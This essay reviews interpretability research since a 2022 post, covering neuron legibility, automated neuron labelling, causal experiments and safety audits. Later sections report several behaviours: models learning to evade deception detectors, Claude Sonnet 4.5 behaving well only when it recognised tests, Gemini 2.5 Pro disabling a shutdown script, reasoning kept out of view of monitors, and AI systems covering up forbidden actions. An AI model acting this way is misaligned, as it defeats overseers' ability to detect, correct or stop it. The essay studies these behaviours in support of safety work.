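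Shone and Dunlap at Anthropic reached a similar result in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026) by examining what a neuron adds to the model's output. They found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but these neurons generally represent related concepts. These results are especially useful because they come from a different company that used a different method.

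The claim about sparsity holds up less well in other models. In *LLMs Are Not Already Clean, Part 1*, the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026) notes that Goodfire's figures come from one model and that the experiment left a block of always-active neurons untouched. Inneratom-ai measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needed to keep its loss within the same 2.9%. The share fell as models grew, from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest, but the largest needed about twenty times as many neurons for each word. Even if each of those neurons were perfectly legible, a full explanation of a single prediction would be longer for larger models.

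Superposition may also survive elsewhere in the network. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a shared vector, the residual stream, which carries information to later layers. In *I Don't Expect Superposition in Transformer MLP Neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects features to overlap in this stream but not in the neurons of the network's MLPs. Linsefors argues that compression is more necessary in the stream, and that overlap everywhere would create too much interference. Linsefors also points out that Goodfire's parameter decomposition found fewer active pieces in the MLPs than there are neurons.

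This would reconcile much of the evidence on both sides. Present results suggest that neurons in large language models are much tidier than most contributors to the 2022 post thought, and the messy extreme looks unlikely. It is much less clear whether whole computations are tidy. Safety researchers also care most about unusual situations. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the pseudonymous testingthewaters (2026) recalls that one of the field's original aims was to anticipate harmful behaviour nobody had yet seen. A description of a neuron that fits ordinary text may not fit text designed to provoke such behaviour.

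### Small jumps in a smooth curve

The quantization model of Michaud and colleagues (2023) shows how a smooth learning curve could hide many small drops in error, as Olah suggested. Suppose a network learns separate skills in order of usefulness, and the k-th skill helps on a share of the text proportional to 1/k^(α+1), where α is a positive constant. After the network has learned n skills, the remaining error is proportional to

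Σ_{k>n} 1/k^(α+1) ≈ 1/(α n^α)

This is a smooth power law, the shape researchers see when they plot a language model's error against its size. With α = 1, learning the second skill removes 39% of the error left after the first, while learning the 101st removes only about 1% of the error left after the 100th. Induction heads are useful and form early, so they would produce a visible drop in error, but most later circuits would not.

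Michaud and colleagues confirmed the effect in small networks trained on many artificial problems at once. The networks learned each problem abruptly, but the average error fell smoothly. The evidence from real language models was mixed. As the models grew, their error fell suddenly on some words but gradually on others. A gradual decline could mean that several skills help predict the same word, or that some learning is not made of separate skills.

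Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra looked for the jumps more directly in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025). They followed models through training and grouped examples whose error changed in the same way at the same time. The overall curve was smooth, but the models improved abruptly on some groups of related examples, in both arithmetic and ordinary language. This supports Olah's view for some skills, but it does not show that such jumps account for the whole curve. It also does not let anyone predict what a large model is about to learn, which was the benefit hoped for in the post.

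Performance can also jump well after a circuit starts to form, as happens in grokking. Nanda and colleagues (2023) studied a small network that seemed to learn modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) all at once. The circuit for the general solution had been growing gradually, and the sudden improvement came late in this process, as the network lost what it had memorised.

That moment may not be well defined. In *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026) first treated circuits as units that compete for survival during training, but came to think that nobody has a clear enough account of what a circuit is. Without one, two researchers could examine the same saved copies of a model and disagree about when a circuit formed.

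### When data points become features

Olah suspected, more specifically, that a network that memorises might use whole training examples as its features instead of general properties. Anthropic's *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, which Olah co-wrote, tested this less than two months after the post. It notes that the earlier toy models had unlimited data, so memorising would not have helped them. The new study trained the same kind of network on fixed sets of examples of different sizes.

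With few examples, the network gave each one its own direction and spaced these directions evenly, as the earlier models had done with features, but with many examples it arranged the general features this way instead. With an intermediate number, it did neither well, and its error on new data rose before falling again as examples were added. This pattern is called double descent, which the post had listed as a separate puzzle of uncertain relevance to interpretability.

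The suspicion was therefore right for the toy model, and it linked two entries on the post's list of theory questions. It was hardly a prediction, though, because the experiments were probably under way when the post appeared. The toy network also has only to compress and restore its input, while a large language model could memorise a passage of text quite differently, for example by spreading it over many neurons that also have general uses.

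### Labels written by machines

The clearest expectation in the post was that machines might soon label neurons. Six months later, in May 2023, OpenAI used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model. GPT-4 read passages that showed how strongly a neuron had activated on each word, then wrote a short explanation of the neuron's behavior. It then used only that explanation to guess the neuron's activations on other text, and OpenAI scored the explanation by how well the guesses matched the real activations.

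The system worked, but most of its labels were poor. Cammarata, who started the project, writes in the 2026 essay that about 1.7% of neurons counted as interpretable by the most generous measure. Cammarata attributes this more to weak tools and old models than to the neurons. These figures don't separate the causes, because the 2023 and 2026 studies used different models and tests.

Newer systems also design experiments to check their own explanations. In July 2025 Anthropic asked AI agents to find the cause of a hidden flaw it had trained into a language model. A single agent succeeded 13% of the time. Pooling the results of many investigations raised the success rate to 42%.

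The agents used by Tigges and colleagues were much better at describing single neurons, an easier task, than at finding hidden flaws. Given an agent's description of a neuron, a second model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. It could also simulate the neuron's strong activations word by word, and putting the simulated values into the network repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off. Using only the descriptions, the system could write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens (words or parts of words).

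The 95% is the least impressive of these results because random text is an easy contrast: hardly any of it resembles what a specialised neuron responds to. For example, one neuron in the study responds to Colorado and, rarely, to tornadoes. The label "Colorado" would score very well on such a test despite leaving out tornadoes. The simulation is a harder test because a wrong value affects what the model does next.

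All this is automation in Robert Kirk's first sense, the interpretation of a given network. The post also warned that automatic labels for polysemantic neurons would themselves be polysemantic, and this has proved right, at least for the simplest systems. In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) report that single-pass labelling methods struggle with neurons that respond to several concepts, and they propose using several agents instead. Goodfire's remedy is to separate a neuron's roles before describing them.

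But a label can be clear and still leave out what a neuron does. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 that adds the name "John" to the output in two unrelated contexts, a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic description based on the inputs that activate the neuron does not mention "John". The post predicted that labels would be unhelpful because they were muddled, which a reader can see, but a reader can't tell from a clear label alone that it omits the neuron's effect.

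## Did its advice on methods and safety impact hold up?

Most of the practical advice in the 2022 post held up, though its authors trusted causal experiments too much. Within two and a half years, researchers had built nearly all the tools they wanted. Ideas about safety impact changed more. By December 2026, the interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic had turned from trying to understand networks completely to working on specific safety problems.

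### Networks with known workings

Two months after the post suggested compiling known programs into networks, DeepMind's *Tracr* (2023) described a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights. For example, a program might compute, at each position in a string, what fraction of the letters so far are x. One layer of the compiled network writes 1 for each x and 0 for every other letter. An attention head then averages these numbers over the positions so far, so the string "x a x x" gives 1, 0.5, 0.67 and 0.75. The compiler gives each variable its own place in the activation vector, so a researcher knows what a method should find there.

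The same tidiness makes compiled networks an easy test. Their designers concede that they are less expressive, efficient and realistic than trained transformers, and that nobody is likely to compile a full language model. *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* (2024) reports that a model trained on pairs of programs and compiled weights recovered the exact program in more than 30% of new cases, and an equivalent program in more than 70%. But that model had learned the patterns produced by one compiler, which would not help it with weights from ordinary training.

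Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues narrowed this gap with *InterpBench* (2024), a set of transformers trained to follow known circuits. Their procedure swaps activations between inputs and trains the network until each swap has the same effect as it would in the known circuit. It also penalizes any effect the rest of the network has on the output. The resulting weights look more like those of an ordinary model, but the circuit is still known. Researchers later applied the idea to large language models by training in a hidden goal and challenging colleagues who did not know the goal to find it.

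### A fruit fly for transformers

The nearest thing to the shared model system that the authors hoped for is Pythia, which Biderman and colleagues at the non-profit EleutherAI and elsewhere released in 2023. Van der Wal and colleagues added more training runs in *PolyPythias* (2025). Together they meet most of the post's four criteria:

| Criterion in the post | What Pythia and its extension offer | Main shortcoming |
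|---|---|---|
| Open models in several sizes | Eight original sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters | Even the largest is small by current standards |
| Several copies from different random starting points | Nine extra runs at each of five sizes | No extra runs above 410 million parameters |
| A training process that others can repeat | 154 saved versions of each original model, with the exact order of the training data | The largest runs are expensive to repeat |
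| Similarity to models in use | A fairly ordinary transformer design | No training to chat, reason at length or act as an agent |

"Current themes in mechanistic interpretability research" predicted that extra copies might be affordable only for small models. Van der Wal and colleagues found that most runs developed in much the same way, but a few were outliers. A result from one copy will therefore usually apply to the others, though researchers have to check.

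The fourth criterion has become the hardest to meet. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind warns that toy models and tiny language models such as GPT-2 Small differ so much from frontier models that studying them may reveal only quirks that don't generalise. The team doesn't rule out such projects but wants a stronger argument for each one. Fruit flies are useful to medicine because they share many genes and basic mechanisms with people. Small language models likewise share mechanisms such as induction heads with large ones, but they don't show the behaviour that now worries safety researchers most.

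The call for better software had the clearest success. Nanda's EasyTransformer became TransformerLens, a free library that loads more than 50 open language models and lets users read, save or replace activations while a model runs. The field also grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years, according to Robert Wiblin's introduction to a 2025 podcast interview with Nanda.

### How to test a cause

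The usual causal experiment in the field is activation patching. In the interview, Nanda explains it with the question of where a language model stores the sports that famous athletes play:

1. Run the model on "What sport does Michael Jordan play?" and save its activations.
2. Run it on "What sport does Babe Ruth play?"
3. Run the second question again, but replace the activations of one chosen part of the model with those saved from the first.
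4. See how far the answer moves from baseball towards basketball.

Let D be the model's score for "basketball" minus its score for "baseball". The effect of the replacement is

(D_patched − D_Ruth) / (D_Jordan − D_Ruth)

Suppose D is 4 for the Jordan question, −3 for the Ruth question and 2.6 after the replacement. The effect is then (2.6 − (−3)) / (4 − (−3)) = 0.8, so replacing this one part produces 80% of the difference between the two answers. The post was right that this is an advantage over neuroscientists, who can't run such an experiment because they can't put a brain back into exactly the same state and change one thing.

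Its example of good causal work was a 2022 study by Meng and colleagues, who used a related method called causal tracing. They garbled the name of a subject, such as the Eiffel Tower, then restored the model's original activations one location at a time to see which ones brought back the right answer. The strongest effects were often in the middle layers. When they edited the weights there so that the model placed the tower in Rome, its answers to related questions changed too. For example, it gave directions to Rome when asked how to get to the tower.

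*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase et al., 2023) tested whether edits work best in the layers with the strongest tracing effects, as they should if tracing shows where a model stores a fact. The researchers edited facts at many layers and found almost no relationship between tracing effects and editing success. Edits often worked well in layers where tracing had found little, and the choice of layer predicted success far better than the tracing result did. The researchers also point out that a successful edit does not by itself show that the chosen location was necessary or the best one available.

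Nanda, speaking to Wiblin, compares the model's factual memory to a database. An edit might replace the record that puts the Eiffel Tower in Paris, or it might add ten new records that put it in Rome and outweigh the old one. The second possibility would explain why an edited model, given "I love the Eiffel Tower. What city was Barack Obama born in?", may answer Rome.

This does not make causal tracing wrong, because tracing shows where restoring information changes an answer, while editing shows where new weights can override the old answer. But Conjecture had described the method as letting researchers "remove that knowledge", and suppressing a fact does not remove it. If the fact were part of a recipe for a biological weapon, someone with access to the weights might be able to undo the suppression and recover it.

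### When the network compensates

Causal experiments are also harder to interpret because other parts of a network compensate when one is removed. Suppose attention head A adds 3 to the score of the right answer while head B adds nothing. A researcher removes A, B starts to add 2, and the score falls by only 1. Judging A by that fall would underestimate its normal contribution by two thirds.

Part of this repair is simple arithmetic, because a transformer rescales its activation vectors. If two components contribute vectors of length 3 and 4 at right angles, their sum has length 5, and rescaling it to length 1 reduces the second contribution to 0.8. Without the first component, the sum has length 4, so the second contributes 1 after rescaling, even though its output before rescaling is the same.

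Other repairs involve components that change what they do. The study of indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small, which the 2022 post cites, had already found "backup" heads that took over when researchers disabled the main ones. McGrath and colleagues at DeepMind (2023) called such compensation the Hydra effect. They found it even in a model trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and so might be expected to teach it to compensate. Rushing and Nanda (2024) found self-repair in several families of models. The repair was usually incomplete and varied a good deal between prompts, and rescaling alone could restore up to 30% of a disabled head's direct effect.

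Researchers can partly account for this by measuring what a component writes directly to the output as well as the effect of removing it. But interventions that are easy to run aren't necessarily easy to interpret, and the post's comparison with biology left this out. Biologists have the same problem when they delete a gene and a related gene compensates.

### How good are the explanations?

*MIB*, a 2025 benchmark by Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, compared causal methods on four tasks and five models. One track tested how well methods found the components and connections that mattered for a task. The other tested how well they found the part of an activation vector that held a particular variable, such as the digit to carry in an addition. Distributed alignment search did best in the second track. It uses training to find directions in the activation vector where swapping values between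 two inputs changes the output as if only that variable had changed. Sparse autoencoder features did no better in this track than individual neurons.

The winner comes directly from causal theory, which supports the post's advice. But Sutter and colleagues proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that, under fairly mild assumptions, a sufficiently flexible search can match any neural network to any algorithm. In one experiment, their search found a perfect match in a language model with random weights that could not do the task. A causal test is therefore informative only if researchers limit how complicated the match may be, and causal theory does not determine what that limit should be.

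Researchers also disagree about how much of a model's behaviour an explanation must cover. A common test replaces part of a model with the researchers' explanation of it and measures how much of the model's improvement over a crude baseline remains. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a 2023 dialogue between safety researchers, one participant objected that even GPT-2 Small achieves most of GPT-4's improvement over such a baseline. An explanation that recovered 90% of that improvement might therefore cover only what a weak and harmless model can do. The participant roughly estimated that recovering anything less than 98% would reduce GPT-4 to the level of GPT-3.5.

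A more optimistic participant replied that the important differences between the two models are probably in a few crucial places, which an incomplete explanation might still capture. The experiment itself could also cause some of the lost performance, since any replacement puts the network into a slightly unusual state. Neither reply helps much with enumerative safety, which the same participant thought would require explaining something like 99.9%. In the best example available, researchers could explain 77% of a single attention head's effect on performance in GPT-2 Small, or 30 to 40% with a more specific account.

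### Training on the signal, and other risks

The post's most specific safety warning was about using interpretability in training. If a developer penalises a model whenever a detector finds signs of deception in its activations, the model can avoid the penalty either by no longer planning deception or by representing the plan in a form the detector misses. Both avoid the penalty equally well, so the penalty itself does not favour honesty. Later experiments show that models trained against such detectors sometimes learn to evade them while continuing to misbehave. The warning was a good one, and it applies to any imperfect detector, even one that worked well before training began.

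An example of the risk that interpretability would help capabilities appeared within six weeks. In *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022), Fu, Dao and colleagues worked on state space models, which keep a running summary of a text and can process long texts with less computation than transformers. To find out why these models were worse at language, the researchers borrowed a test from Anthropic's work on induction heads, in which a model must recall what followed an earlier appearance of a symbol. Existing state space models mostly failed it. The team designed H3, a component that could store a symbol and compare it with later ones, and the resulting model came close to a transformer in predicting ordinary text. Mamba, a better-known architecture from 2023, builds on H3.

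This is almost exactly the route the post described. It is less clear how much interpretability research contributed to H3. Machine-learning researchers already used similar recall tests that did not come from interpretability, so the H3 team might have found the weakness anyway. Most leading language models also continued to be based on transformers.

### From complete understanding to practical tasks

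The largest departure from the 2022 outlook came from people who had helped shape it. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda's team announced that it had given up complete reverse-engineering as its goal. It now chooses a safety problem, finds a task on current models that stands in for it (a "proxy task"), and tries the simplest methods first. The team was disappointed with progress towards the earlier goal, including its own work on sparse autoencoders, and lists self-repair among the remaining obstacles. Nanda told Wiblin that interpretability had gone from a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal".

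The team's main example is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model released in September 2025. On Anthropic's existing tests its measured rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well when it noticed one. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic took the model's activations on a prompt that suggested a test and on one that suggested real use, and subtracted the second from the first to get a direction v. During the tests they then changed each activation vector a to

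a′ = a − cv

where c sets the strength of the change. With its awareness of tests reduced, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. In a talk that December, Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, stressed that a single pair of prompts had been enough and that the search for near-complete understanding had contributed nothing.

The 8% is not a reliable estimate of how the model behaves in ordinary use. Changing activations can have side effects, and DeepMind's team calls ruling them out a core difficulty of such work. Changes along several other directions stopped the model from mentioning tests but did not bring back the misbehaviour. Transformer's news report on the audit, *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*, says that suppressing such representations raised misbehaviour only in some cases. The experiment does show that the 0% was not trustworthy, which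 was valuable to know before release.

Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on weight-sparse transformers, defended the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao compares practical methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, which is slow and can mislead, whereas a proper debugger reveals many wrong assumptions at once. Gao also argues that future AI systems will differ greatly from current ones, and that a safety method is more likely to keep working on them, or to give warning before it fails, if people know why it works.

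Gao argues that ambitious work does have a measure of progress, because researchers can replace parts of a model with their explanations and see whether it still performs. On the strictest such measures, every existing technique scores "precisely zero", which Gao takes as a reason to value rigour more highly. One commenter thought the goal unattainable, because answering even one question about a model with certainty would mean ruling out hidden structure anywhere in the network that might change the answer, and no person can hold that much detail in mind. Another commenter defended Gao by returning to the danger of hidden thoughts, arguing that developers who act on the signal from practical methods gradually encourage models to evade it, while a deeper understanding might let them correct the cause.

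The two positions differ mostly over how soon results are needed and how to divide research effort. DeepMind's team wants results within about ten years and gives considerable weight to powerful AI arriving in two to five years, but it does not think ambitious work should stop. Gao accepts that full understanding may be impossible but thinks the potential benefit justifies the attempt. If Nick Cammarata's claim that neurons are already legible holds up, that attempt would take less effort.

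### What the 2022 map lacked

The post's remedies for self-deception help researchers check whether an explanation is true, but not whether it is useful. DeepMind's team spent the first half of 2024 improving how accurately its sparse autoencoders reconstructed activations, and Nanda later said the team had learned little from this. The team learned more once it compared sparse autoencoders with simpler methods on practical tasks. Practical tasks can also mislead, because a lie detector that recognised only explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now" would score well on an easy test but miss a careful liar.

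The post also doesn't mention test awareness, although Peter S. Park's objection in the comments concerned a model that behaves well only while researchers are watching. By 2026, models were routinely aware of being tested. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models, and that its internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use. The effects on its behaviour had so far been modest.

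The post also does not cover agents or long written reasoning. The experiments it discusses examine how a network produces one output from one input. A reasoning model may write thousands of words before it answers, choosing each partly at random and then using it as input for the next. An agent also runs programs and responds to the results. A sentence the model wrote much earlier may therefore be the cause of an action. Methods that trace influence backwards through a network's arithmetic fail at each random choice.

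At first, models' written reasoning made interpretability look less necessary. DeepMind's team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down before it had finished a set of maths problems. The researchers read the model's reasoning and, without needing to examine its activations, found that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they told it to prioritise shutdown, it always complied.

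That convenience may not last. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey says that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is also harder to monitor. Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to break networks into parts and explain how the parts work together. It now favours research likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, especially monitoring for misbehaviour that a model does not put into words and finding the causes of incidents. Claude and other AI systems have already attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the models were "thinking" at the time.

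One of the team's newer tools suits that purpose. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe an activation vector in words and another to rebuild the vector from the description. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model internally represented its situation as a test but did not mention this in its output. Agents with the tool also investigated a deliberately misaligned model more successfully than agents without it. Because the training rewards accurate reconstruction of the vector and does not directly reward true descriptions, the researchers checked their audit findings with other methods.
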